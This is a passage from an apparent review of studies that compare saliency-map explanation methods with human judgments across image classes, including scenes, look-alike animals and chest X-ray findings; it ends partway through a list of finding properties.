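*Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Dawoud, Samek and colleagues, 2023) came closest to repeating the comparison. It used 17 classes, such as bald eagle, horse and school bus, with six photographs of each. A website uncovered each photograph in 15 steps, starting with the pixels a map ranked highest, while people typed guesses. Three sets of maps came from LRP, occlusion and ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a picture with examples it has learned. A fourth, for comparison, came from people who had marked the most informative parts of each picture. The 76 people who registered completed 3,836 rounds, or about 56 for each combination of class and method.

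Dawoud and colleagues report that the methods' efficiency "varies considerably across different object categories". With LRP, people needed few pixels to recognise airliners, while occlusion did particularly badly on missiles. This suggests a class can be easy for one method and hard for another, which an average over methods would hide. But these are the only examples they give. They conclude that the best method seems to depend on the specific image. They also looked for groups of images with similar results and found none, though they describe their pool of participants as modest.

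The newest of these studies, by Kazmierczak and colleagues, also uses the most modern networks, including two vision transformers and ResNet-50, a convolutional network. It covers 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images. Annotators generally rated maps from ResNet-50 higher than maps from the transformers. The animals that did well with VGG-16 might therefore not be the ones that do well with a newer network. The study mainly compares methods, questions and networks, so it doesn't show whether this is the case.

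Studies that uncover a picture piece by piece have a further difficulty because some objects are easier than others to recognise from a small part. A patch of stripes may be enough to identify a tiger, while a patch of grey skin could belong to several animals. The tiger's map would then score better than the grey animal's, even if both maps were equally good.

One way to check for this is to also uncover pixels at random. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) did so with about 3,200 online workers, 95 classes of animals and 30 classes of food. With ten photographs per class and ten evaluations for each photograph and method, it collected 100 evaluations for every combination of class and method. That is enough for a far more reliable version of the grids for the 20 animals, but the paper reports only averages for animals and for food.

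Those averages do differ between animals and food. Lu and colleagues used a score that approaches 1 when people recognise the object from very few pixels. Grad-CAM scored 0.752 on animals and 0.639 on food, and guided backpropagation scored 0.696 and 0.469. They think animals probably scored higher because they are easier to recognise. But with random pixels the scores were almost the same, at 0.354 and 0.334, which suggests that the maps, or the networks behind them, may also have been better for animals. The random baseline can't prove this, because scattered pixels may be too hard to read to show any difference in how recognisable the objects are.

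## Experiments comparing objects, rooms and landscapes

The classes in the surveys of animals and food differ in many ways at once, so the surveys can't show which property of a class makes its maps better or worse. Müller and colleagues chose categories that differ in the kind of evidence that identifies them. A lighthouse or a windmill is a single object. An office and a dining room both contain tables and chairs, so people recognise each by its combination of objects. A desert or a wheat field has no defining object, so people recognise it by overall properties such as openness and colour.

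The group first tested whether Grad-CAM highlights the same places as people do, and later whether people can recognise a picture from the highlighted places alone. In the first test, Grad-CAM agreed with people most on objects. In the second, however, objects were the category where its highlights did worst compared with the parts people had chosen.

### Comparing Grad-CAM with gaze and drawings

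Twenty-five people categorised 60 photographs, ten from each category, by pressing one of six keys. They went through the photographs three times. In the first round, an eye tracker recorded where they looked while they decided. In the second, they deliberately looked at the areas that mattered most for their decision. In the third, they drew a polygon around the most relevant area with a mouse.

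These tasks have different weaknesses. People tend to look at the centre of a picture and at anything that stands out, such as a boat near a lighthouse, even if it doesn't help them decide. Drawing avoids this, but people may not know what they use to decide, and may outline a whole object that they recognised from one detail.

Müller and colleagues used ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network, as the classifier. They trained it on Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of place. The correct category was among its top five predictions 85% of the time. They computed each Grad-CAM map for the correct category, even when the network predicted another, so some of the difference between categories could come from pictures the network misclassified.

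For each photograph and task, the researchers combined the data from all 25 people into one map. They then kept only the highest-ranked 5% of every map, whether it came from people or from Grad-CAM. They chose such a small area partly because people looked at very little of the object photographs. For some, the 25 people together looked at only slightly more than 5% of the picture.

When two masks are the same size, the Dice score is the share of one mask that lies inside the other. The table shows the average Dice scores between the human and Grad-CAM masks.

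| Human mask | Objects | Rooms | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Deliberate gaze | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The three averages differed by a statistically significant amount, and image type accounted for about 45% of the variation in overlap between pictures. This is stronger evidence than the survey of 20 animals, because each type had 20 photographs and the analysis treated the photographs, not the people, as the sample. A single odd picture therefore could not have produced the result.

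However, each type had only two categories, and the two indoor ones differed. Dining rooms gave results like those for lighthouses and windmills because attention centred on the table, while offices gave results like those for deserts and wheat fields because attention spread across the room. Overlap therefore seems to depend on how concentrated the evidence is, which the label "indoor scene" indicates only roughly. Müller and colleagues add that a close-up of petals filling the frame would be an object by name but would probably give results like those for a landscape.

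An earlier eye-tracking study with 45 people, *Comparing object recognition in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2021), found that saliency maps matched gaze better for animate objects than for inanimate ones. This may be because faces attracted people's attention. The match can therefore vary between kinds of object too.

### How low the overlap could go

Masks can overlap by accident, so the right baseline for a Dice score is the score expected by chance, not zero. If two masks each cover 5% of a picture and one is placed at random, about 5% of it will fall inside the other, for a score of about 0.05. Drawings of landscapes scored 0.06, so they matched Grad-CAM about as well as randomly placed masks would.

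The two gaze masks did slightly better on landscapes, at 0.13. Müller and colleagues noticed that people's gaze and Grad-CAM both concentrated on conspicuous features such as the horizon, the edges of objects and farm machinery, and rarely on plain sand. The overlap may therefore reflect a shared bias towards whatever stands out. Comparing each human mask with the Grad-CAM mask of a different photograph would be a better baseline than random placement, because it would also account for any bias towards certain parts of the frame.

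### How high the overlap could go

A perfect score of 1 is also unrealistic, because the human masks did not match one another. The average overlap between masks from the three human tasks was 0.61 for objects, 0.44 for rooms and 0.30 for landscapes. Masks from drawings and from ordinary gaze overlapped by only 0.17 for landscapes.

In the drawings on photographs of objects, people mostly agreed on what to select and differed only in how carefully they traced it. On photographs of deserts, some outlined all of the sand and others outlined a small patch. The area selected by at least one person averaged 14% of the picture for objects, 74% for rooms and 61% for landscapes. If many people outline most of a desert, nearly all of the sand gets a similar count and small chance differences determine which 5% ranks highest, so no map could reliably match the resulting mask.

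One way to allow for this is to subtract the chance level of 0.05 from both kinds of overlap, then divide Grad-CAM's figure by the human one. The result is about 68% for objects, 54% for rooms and 24% for landscapes. Disagreement in the human reference therefore explains part of the drop, but a large gap remains.

That calculation is rough because the human figures compare three tasks done by the same 25 people, so they don't measure how well one person agrees with another. Building the reference with some people and testing it on others would give a better ceiling. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, did this for maps that predict where people will look, which researchers also call saliency maps although they don't explain a classifier. On news photographs that people viewed at home, a map built from other viewers' gaze ranked a place that someone had looked at above a random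 place 73.5% of the time. A map that simply marked the centre did so 71.5% of the time.

Most of the apparent agreement between those viewers therefore came from a shared habit of looking at the middle. People also looked at the centre of the landscape photographs, even when nothing informative was there. Grad-CAM's maps showed no sign of this centre bias. The overlap of 0.44 between the two gaze masks for landscapes is thus probably too high a ceiling, and the remaining gap between Grad-CAM and people may be smaller than calculated.

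### Why correlation showed no effect

Müller and colleagues also compared the full Grad-CAM and human maps, without a cut-off, by correlating their values across all pixels. Image type made no significant difference to the correlation, which averaged 0.40 for objects, 0.34 for rooms and 0.38 for landscapes. Correlation with drawings was over 0.5 for every type, and correlation with gaze was around 0.3 or lower.

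The two measures can disagree. For example, a photograph of a desert might consist of 20 equal cells, ten of sky and ten of sand. The human map might give 0.1 to each sky cell, 0.9 to one sand cell and 0.8 to the other nine. Grad-CAM might give the same values but put its 0.9 on a different sand cell. The highest-ranked 5% of each map is then a single cell, a different one in each, so the Dice score is 0. The correlation is 0.996, because both maps give sand much higher values than sky.

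A picture of a lighthouse can produce the opposite result. If people look only at the lighthouse, the map of where they looked is zero almost everywhere else. Grad-CAM gives some weight to every part of the picture, and variation in its background values lowers the correlation between the two maps even when both peak in the same place.

Müller and colleagues concluded that the Dice score on small masks compares where attention peaks, while correlation compares how attention spreads over the whole picture. They rejected the explanation that drawings scored so well on correlation simply because it is higher for maps that cover a lot of the picture. Their reason was that the correlation between drawings and ordinary gaze rose from 0.28 for objects to 0.50 for rooms, although the areas that the drawings and gaze covered became much less alike.

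In landscapes, Grad-CAM's peaks fall in different places from people's, but many places in these pictures are equally good evidence for the category. The difference therefore doesn't by itself show that Grad-CAM is worse on landscapes.

### Recognising a picture from 5% of it

Overlap doesn't show whether the highlighted area is informative. To test this, the group masked the same 60 photographs in black, leaving only the most important 5% visible, and asked new participants to recognise the pictures (*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2024). Each photograph had four versions, with segments from deliberate gaze, drawing, Grad-CAM and a method called XRAI.

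XRAI starts from the scattered pixel contributions that Integrated Gradients computes. It separately divides the image into regions of similar appearance, without using the classifier, and ranks these regions by the contributions of the pixels inside them. Its maps therefore show connected areas that follow visible edges, whereas Grad-CAM's show smooth, coarse patches.

In the first experiment, 24 people saw a category name for one second, followed by a segment, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Half of the pairs matched, so guessing would produce 50% errors. The wrong names came from any of the other five categories, which made them easy to reject. For example, someone who saw a dark square could rule out "desert" without realising that the square was a computer screen.

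A second experiment, with 24 new people, removed this shortcut by always using the other category of the same type as the wrong name, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. Afterwards, 32 participants from the two experiments rated how well each segment showed its category, from 1 to 10. The table gives the errors and response times from the second experiment, together with the ratings.

| Image type | Measure | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
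|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Errors | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Objects | Response time | 900 ms | 828 ms | 1,059 ms | 947 ms |
| Objects | Rating | 9.4 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Rooms | Errors | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Rooms | Response time | 1,026 ms | 995 ms | 976 ms | 1,292 ms |
| Rooms | Rating | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Landscapes | Errors | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
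| Landscapes | Response time | 1,014 ms | 947 ms | 1,002 ms | 1,088 ms |
| Landscapes | Rating | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

With Grad-CAM, people recognised rooms as well as from segments that other people had chosen, but they made more than three times as many errors on objects. XRAI did nearly as well as the human segments on objects but much worse on rooms. The pattern was similar in the easier experiment, where Grad-CAM's error rates were 11.9% for objects, 5.4% for rooms and 11.3% for landscapes, and XRAI's were 9.2%, 12.5% and 17.9%.

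Müller and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM was easy to interpret for rooms and landscapes but not for objects. For landscapes, this is true only in comparison with segments selected by other people. People's error rate with Grad-CAM was 15.0% for both landscapes and objects, but they also found landscapes harder with the human-selected segments. It is also less certain that XRAI did worse than Grad-CAM on landscapes, because the difference was statistically significant only in the easier of the two experiments.

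Both methods explained the same network's scores for the same photographs, so at least part of the reversal comes from how each method suits each kind of picture. XRAI favours regions with clear edges. In rooms it often selected the seat of a chair, the legs of a table, a window or a dark screen, none of which identifies the room. In wheat fields it sometimes selected a tree. Grad-CAM tended to select the dishes on a dining table, along with some of their surroundings.

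An earlier evaluation found that XRAI highlights objects more precisely than Grad-CAM. Müller and colleagues point out that it used only ImageNet, where most photographs show a prominent object, so it may have missed XRAI's problems with rooms.

### Why high overlap can go with poor recognition

The regions that Grad-CAM and people selected overlapped most for objects, but people recognised objects much less well from Grad-CAM segments than from human ones. Both can be true because Grad-CAM tended to select the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill, while people preferred the upper part, which is more distinctive.

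Suppose that Grad-CAM's segment covers exactly the bottom half of a lighthouse. Every highlighted pixel lies on the lighthouse, so the map counts as a hit and has an IoU of 0.5 with the full outline. But the segment leaves out the lantern at the top, and the base of a lighthouse can look a lot like the base of a windmill.

Grad-CAM's errors were more obvious in a few photographs. It entirely missed a lighthouse in snow, and in a town scene it highlighted a car.

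Low overlap between a Grad-CAM map and the region a person selects is harmless in landscapes where the evidence is the same everywhere. In a picture of a desert, the two may select patches of sand at opposite ends, and each patch shows a desert equally well. But when the evidence is in one small part of an object, a map can overlap the object well and still miss that part.

The result for objects may not apply to objects in general, because lighthouses and windmills are both tall, with their most distinctive part at the top. Grad-CAM might do better on objects whose parts are equally informative. But its disadvantage was fairly consistent across the 20 photographs, while any disadvantage for XRAI on objects came from only two of them.

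### What the network could recognise

If Grad-CAM highlights the base of a lighthouse, the network may rely on the base, or Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong place. Müller and colleagues gave the masked pictures to the same ResNet-152 and checked whether the right category was among its top five predictions out of 365 categories. Of the 20 photographs of objects, 16 passed this test when masked using drawings, 10 using XRAI, 7 using gaze and 6 using Grad-CAM.

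The part that Grad-CAM ranked highest was therefore not the part from which the network could best recognise the object. This suggests that Grad-CAM, and not just the network, caused the poor segments. This isn't proof, because the base of the tower may contribute to the score only in combination with the rest of the picture, and so look unimportant when the rest is removed.

People recognised objects almost equally well from gaze segments and drawing segments, which showed similar content, but the network did far worse with the gaze segments. Müller and colleagues suspect that the shape of the mask caused this, because the gaze segments often consisted of separate blobs with sharp edges. Perhaps the network, unlike people, could not ignore this fragmentation. If so, the results of such a test depend on the shape of the visible area as well as its content.

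Segment size mattered even more. With 5% visible, the network never had the right room among its top five answers, whichever method had chosen the segment. The network did better on rooms and landscapes as Müller and colleagues enlarged the segments in steps. For rooms, XRAI overtook all the other methods at about 25%, and with more than 30% visible, the network's top five answers included the right room for about 90% of the photographs. People had done worst with XRAI's segments at 5%, but Müller and colleagues did not test them with larger segments, so it remains unclear whether XRAI would overtake the other methods for people too.

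Larger segments generally didn't improve the network's performance on objects, and with drawings and XRAI it fell as more of the surroundings became visible. Comparing classes at a single segment size can therefore favour classes whose evidence fits in a segment of that size.

Even so, people and the network agreed in part. Both did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM on objects. On landscapes, the network's top five answers included the right one for three photographs with Grad-CAM and none with XRAI. People also did better with Grad-CAM on landscapes, but a difference of three photographs is very little evidence that the network did too.

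Müller and colleagues warn against measuring such agreement by pooling all the pictures. If objects are easy for both people and the network, and landscapes are hard for both, their scores will correlate across the whole set. This could happen even if the lighthouse pictures that people find easy are no easier for the network than other lighthouse pictures. A study would have to calculate the correlation separately for each type, using far more than 20 photographs of each.

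### When maps help people

Hiding 95% of a picture can measure what a segment contains, but it makes the task harder than it would be without any map. To find out whether maps are useful in practice, researchers have to compare people who see the whole picture and a map with people who see only the picture. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reviewed 68 studies with people. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. These add up to more than 47 because a study could find different effects under different conditions.

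The task made the greatest difference to how much the maps helped people. They helped most consistently when people were looking for faults in a model, such as a classifier's reliance on an artefact in its training data. They also helped as feedback for people learning to tell similar categories apart. The maps were mostly useful for tasks about the model when the model was wrong, but were useful for tasks about the picture only when the model was right.

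Map quality mattered less than one might expect. For example, people estimated the ages of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps, probably because the hard part was turning wrinkles into a number of years, which a map can't help with. In such tasks, a difference in map quality between classes may have no practical effect. It should matter more when people have to find something. In a quality control study that used simulated highlights, people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with none.

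The review found little evidence about which images benefit from maps. In one medical study, maps improved diagnosis only when the disease was present, and led physicians to see disease when it was absent. Only the experiments with masked photographs compared single objects with rooms and landscapes. The review states that people in these experiments could easily use maps for single objects and had more trouble with the other types. The average ratings across all four kinds of segment fit that summary, at 8.6 for objects, 6.4 for rooms and 6.7 for landscapes, but the Grad-CAM results don't, because its segments produced more than twice as many errors for objects as for rooms.

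Overall, the review concludes that maps help when people can tell what evidence the model used from its location alone. A map that highlights a copyright tag makes the problem obvious, but one that highlights a fox's face doesn't show which feature of the face the model used.

Both of the group's studies used ResNet-152, so they don't show whether newer models have the same pattern. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) examines models that can compare a picture with a written phrase. In an online study in June and July 2025, people marked the regions of seven artworks they considered relevant to a phrase such as "convex mirror" or "Virgin Mary". They then ranked maps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, for the same phrase.

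The phrases range from a small object to a whole figure, so the study comes close to comparing types of evidence. But with only seven artworks, the effect of a phrase is hard to separate from the effect of its painting. The rankings also measure how well a map matches people's expectations, which can differ from how much information the highlighted area gives them, as the masked photographs show.

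## Categories that look alike

A saliency map shows only where the evidence is. If it highlights a fox's ears, it doesn't show whether the classifier responds to their length, shape or colour. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) proposed in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that this is why maps help people least when two classes differ by a subtle property of the same region.

A classifier may also give two look-alike classes nearly the same weights, which makes their maps for a single photograph nearly identical. Contrastive maps, which subtract one class's evidence from another's, can make the two maps differ more, but they still don't show which property mattered.

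### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin and colleagues tested whether maps help people predict a classifier's answers, including its mistakes. They recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their screening. Each person worked on one of three pairs of classes:

- **Husky or wolf.** Can maps reveal a bias? The classifier told the animals apart by whether the background was snow or grass. Half of its answers in the experiment were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help.
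- **Two families of plants, from their leaves.** Can maps teach people a strategy they would not discover themselves? The outline of the leaf doesn't separate these families, so people had to look at details such as the veins and edges.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** Can maps explain why a good classifier fails? Colin and colleagues chose this pair from ImageNet because the network often confused the two species. Again, half of the answers were wrong.

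The study had eight conditions, with about 30 people in each for every pair. Six groups saw maps from different attribution methods, and one saw no maps. The last group saw control maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture, without using the classifier.

In each of the experiment's three sessions, people studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most conditions, the maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs, shown without maps because a map might have given away the answer.

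The utility score is the accuracy of people who trained with a method's maps divided by the accuracy of those who trained without maps, combined over the three sessions. For huskies and wolves, people averaged 82.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.6% without maps, so Grad-CAM scored 1.34. A score below 1 means people did worse with the maps.

The table shows the utility scores, along with a measure of how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked.

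| Method | Husky/wolf: utility | Husky/wolf: similarity | Leaves: utility | Leaves: similarity | Foxes: utility | Foxes: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 0.304 | 1.13 | 0.334 | 1.00 | 0.378 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 0.292 | 1.11 | 0.411 | 0.98 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 0.285 | 1.13 | 0.286 | 0.93 | 0.384 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 0.241 | 1.10 | 0.312 | 0.90 | 0.380 |
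| Occlusion | 1.22 | 0.282 | 1.10 | 0.277 | 0.92 | 0.410 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 0.309 | 1.05 | 0.440 | 0.95 | 0.378 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave statistically significant improvements for huskies and wolves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so for leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The control maps scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so just having something extra to look at did not help much.

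Plain gradients tied for last on huskies and wolves but came first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because gradient maps break up broad areas, such as a snowy background, into speckles, while Grad-CAM and occlusion can't precisely mark details as fine as leaf veins.

Huskies and wolves also look alike, yet maps helped most with that pair because the classifier's evidence was snow and grass. How much a map helps therefore depends on whether the evidence for the two categories looks alike, not on whether the animals do. This may also be why tigers did well in the survey of twenty animals despite resembling bobcats.

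### Does similarity predict usefulness?

Colin and colleagues first looked for other reasons why maps failed with the foxes. Scores on a perturbation test of faithfulness did not explain the failure, and the least useful methods for the other two pairs were among the most faithful. The fox maps were also not noticeably more complex, judging by how well they compressed as image files.

The similarity score for two classes is 1 minus the LPIPS distance between the patches that each method ranked highest in pictures of those classes. LPIPS uses features computed by a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people.

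Methods tended to be less useful when the patches looked more alike. Over the 18 combinations of method and pair in the table, the correlation between similarity and usefulness is −0.75. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps might stop being useful once similarity passes a threshold.

The evidence for a threshold is weak, because the 18 points come from only three pairs of classes. The average similarity was 0.29 for huskies and wolves, 0.34 for leaves and 0.39 for foxes, and the average utility was 1.17, 1.10 and 0.95, respectively. Utility fell as similarity rose, as predicted, but three pairs would show this order by chance one time in six.

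The correlation is −0.97 for huskies and wolves, but only −0.31 for the foxes. The husky and wolf result suggests that methods are more useful when they pick out visibly different evidence, such as snow and grass. Only the method changes within a pair, so the correlation provides little evidence about which classes are hard to explain.

A simple similarity threshold also doesn't fit one result: Integrated Gradients helped people significantly on leaves, even though its similarity there (0.411) was slightly above every score for the foxes.

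The pairs differ in more than how alike the animals look. The classifier's mistakes on huskies and wolves followed a simple rule about the background, but its mistakes on foxes may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 examples. In that case, the maps would have failed even if the two species had looked completely different.

### Explanations that show more than a place

If people need to know what the evidence is, explanations that show it should help with the foxes. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a method that finds recurring visual patterns in a network's activations, then shows people example crops of each pattern and a map of where it appears. On the same three pairs, the method scored 1.53 for huskies and wolves and 1.15 for leaves, but only 0.87 for foxes.

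This is evidence against the idea that the fox maps were useless because they lacked information about the property. It doesn't rule the idea out, because people who see a crop of a fox's ear still have to work out which property of the ear matters.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 465 people in *VisionLogic*. Their method blurs a region to check whether an internal feature of the network switches off, then shows people the regions where it does. It scored 0.98 for kit and red foxes and 1.10 for otters and beavers, which also look alike. Resemblance alone may therefore not make explanations useless. For otters and beavers, however, they report a significant advantage only over two other explanation methods, not over having no explanation.

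The new fox result is also hard to compare with the old one. Without explanations, people correctly predicted 86% of the classifier's answers about foxes, compared with 60% in the original experiment. The highest possible utility score in the new experiment was therefore only about 1.17. A classifier's answers about the same two species can evidently be easy or hard to predict, depending on the photographs and the network.

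Dog breeds are another example of classes that look alike. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen (2021) found that people who worked with an AI and its maps classified breeds less accurately than the AI did alone. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of involving a person, who may overrule the AI's correct answers.

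### Why the maps for two classes can coincide

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the classifier's weights. In networks with a simple final layer, Grad-CAM's channel weights for a class are proportional to the classifier's weights for that class, so two classes with nearly equal weights have nearly equal maps. For a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the map for the correct species was almost identical to the map for the grandala, another blue bird that differs mainly in wing colour.

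Suppose a network has one channel each for a blue body, a brown wing and a beak. The weights on these channels are (3, 1, 1) for species A and (3, 0.4, 1) for species B. The cosine similarity of the two lists is 0.98; it would be 1 if they were exactly proportional. The table shows the contributions for a photograph of species A in which each patch activates its own channel at a strength of 1.

| Patch | Species A | Species B | A − B | A − 0.6 × B |
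|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue body | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Brown wing | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Beak | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Species A scores 5 and species B scores 4.4, and the whole difference comes from the wing. But the body is by far the brightest part of both maps. Subtracting B's contributions from A's leaves only the wing.

This may have affected the map-matching task in the survey of twenty animals, because a network's top-ranked answers are likely to include classes with similar weights. People could then fail to find the right map even if every map faithfully showed the evidence for its class.

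The subtraction has to come before Grad-CAM replaces negative totals with zero. If a position contributes −1 to species A and −3 to species B, it favours A by 2. Both finished maps show zero there, so subtracting them would miss this evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps also gave noisy results.

By default, the method subtracts only 0.6 times the other class's weights and averages the results for the three most similar classes. In the example, the body would still be brighter than the wing, though by much less than before. Subtracting a larger fraction isolates finer details.

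They tested the method on birds, cars, aircraft and fish with two vision transformers. To score a map, they removed the top 5% of its pixels and measured how much more the network's confidence fell for the correct class than for the most similar class. On Caltech-UCSD Birds, with one of the transformers, the method scored 0.112, compared with 0.101 for Grad-CAM. The gain is modest, and the score measures what the method was designed to do. The method did not help when the classifier's prediction was wrong.

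A contrastive map also depends on the comparison class. When Zhang and colleagues changed the comparison species for one photograph of an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, the map moved to the wing, the head or the back. The choice matters less among unrelated classes. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the map for a bull mastiff was the same against most of the other 999 ImageNet classes, such as golf balls and minibuses, but showed how the two breeds differ when the comparison class was a boxer.

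### CASE

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how often maps for competing classes coincide, and built another contrastive version of Grad-CAM. CASE finds the classes that the network most often confuses with the target class on a separate set of images. It averages their gradients into a single gradient, c, and removes the part of the target's gradient, g, that points in the same direction:

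g′ = g − [(g · c) / (c · c)] c.

CASE then makes the map from g′ and the activations. In the two-species example, the weights can serve as the gradients. The dot product of A's and B's weights is 10.4, and the dot product of B's weights with themselves is 10.16. CASE therefore multiplies B's weights by 10.4/10.16, or about 1.02, and subtracts the result from A's. This leaves about (−0.07, 0.59, −0.02), and after the negative values are removed, only the wing is bright.

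Williamson and colleagues measured class sensitivity by making maps for the network's two highest-ranked classes and comparing the top 5% of pixels in each. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. They used about 400 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each of four convolutional networks. They tested faithfulness by removing the top 5% of pixels and recording how far the network's confidence fell.

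| Network | Grad-CAM: overlap test | CASE: overlap test | Grad-CAM: fall in confidence | CASE: fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Failed | Passed | 19.2 points | 20.5 points |
| DenseNet | Passed | Passed | 11.3 points | 11.6 points |
| ResNet | Failed | Passed | 13.6 points | 14.1 points |
| VGG | Failed | Passed | 13.3 points | 13.2 points |

CASE was the only one of six methods to pass on all four networks. It was about as faithful as Grad-CAM, since none of the differences in confidence between the two was statistically significant. On VGG, two other variants of Grad-CAM caused significantly larger falls in confidence than CASE did.

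The overlap test is lenient, since a method could pass with nearly ten times the 5% overlap expected by chance. Random maps would also pass easily, so the test should be used with a measure of faithfulness.

CASE also has a built-in advantage because it removes much of what the two classes' maps share. If a method simply subtracts B's contributions from A's for one map and A's from B's for the other, no position can be positive in both. CASE's maps can still overlap because it uses a projection and several commonly confused classes.

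The result also depends on which layer the maps come from. DenseNet passed with every method when the maps came from its last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for most classes. Williamson and colleagues retrained it five times on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and every method passed each time. But when they used a later layer of the ImageNet network, in which nearly all channels were active, only CASE and one other method passed. Grad-CAM can therefore fail to separate two classes because of the layer it uses, even when the network separates them well.

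CASE needs an extra gradient computation for every class it compares, although three are usually enough. It also needs reliable counts of which classes the network confuses, which may be hard to get from small or unbalanced datasets. If two classes had almost identical gradients, very little would remain after the subtraction. Williamson and colleagues found no such case among 4,774 maps, but they counted only remainders below a millionth of the original gradient, or a ten-thousandth in their loosest check. They would not have counted a remainder of 1%, which could look as bright as any other once software scales the map for display.

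Williamson and colleagues did not test CASE with people, and it still shows only which parts of an image matter. If a classifier distinguishes two kinds of fox by the shape of their ears, a perfect contrastive map highlights the ears, but the viewer still has to guess that their shape is what matters.

They also don't break the results down by pair of classes. They illustrate the method with pairs such as a green lizard and an American chameleon, or a valley and a cliff, but pool all the images in their tests. The results therefore don't show whether overlap is greater for look-alike classes, or whether CASE helps those classes most. Comparing each pair's overlap with the similarity of the two classes' weights would answer both questions.

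## Maps compared with radiologists' outlines

The photographs in the earlier studies differed in many ways that nobody measured. Saporta and colleagues studied chest X-rays, where the classes are findings, meaning things a radiologist would report, such as an enlarged heart or a chest tube. They measured four properties of the findings, such as size, and tested whether these were linked to better or worse maps.

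### Two groups of radiologists

The networks learned from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled only with the findings each one shows. An X-ray can show several findings, so the networks give each finding its own probability. The test set contained 668 X-rays from 500 patients.

Two radiologists drew the reference outlines of ten findings on the test X-rays. Three other radiologists, who knew which findings were present, drew their own outlines and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference is the human benchmark. Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging (AIMI) publishes the outlines as CheXlocalize, and later studies have reused them.

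Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods. They ran Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, and Integrated Gradients on three convolutional architectures (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4), but ran Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion only on DenseNet-121. They averaged each map over many saved versions of a network. With DenseNet-121 and Grad-CAM, the averaged maps had a higher IoU than maps from the best single version for all ten findings.

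Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally localised best, so the detailed results use that pair. The comparison included only X-rays with both an outline and a map for the finding, to keep classification errors out of the scores.

### Differences between findings

Grad-CAM's IoU was 24.0% below the human benchmark on average, and its hit rate was 29.4% below. The IoU was significantly worse than the benchmark for five findings and significantly better for two. The hit rate was significantly worse for seven and better for none.

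Lung lesions, such as nodules and masses, had the largest gap. Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 65.9% below. However, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate gap is wide, from 35.3% to 91.7%, because lesions were rare. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used the 720 frontal X-rays from CheXpert's validation and test sets, and only 10 of them showed a lesion.

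A network can recognise a class very well and still have poor saliency maps for it, as with support devices such as pacemakers, tubes and catheters. The AUROC for devices was 0.969, one of the highest of the ten classes, but the maps had an average IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.355, compared with a hit rate above 0.9 for the radiologists.

This may be partly because radiologists were told to ignore heart monitor wires and stickers on the skin when drawing the outlines. If the network treats those wires as a sign that a patient has other devices, a map that faithfully highlights them counts as wrong. Saporta and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the wires this way.

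For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 128.1% higher than the radiologists'. An earlier preprint gave 56.1%, which is roughly the same gap as a percentage of Grad-CAM's score. Because an IoU can't exceed 1, the radiologists' average must have been below 0.44. The two groups of radiologists therefore disagreed a lot about the extent of consolidation. Grad-CAM had no significant advantage on hit rate, which doesn't depend on drawing the edges exactly, so its high relative IoU is probably due more to the weak benchmark than to the quality of its maps.

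### Size, shape and number

Saporta and colleagues first looked through the maps with a radiologist. The highlighted areas tended to be much larger than the outlines, spilled over anatomical boundaries and often merged several separate areas of disease into one. They then measured four properties of each outlined finding:

- **Size** is the share of the X-ray that the finding covers.
- **Elongation** is the long side divided by the short side of the smallest rectangle that fits around the finding.
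- **Irregular shape** is the share of that rectangle that the finding leaves empty.
- **Number of instances** is how many separate areas the radiologists outlined.

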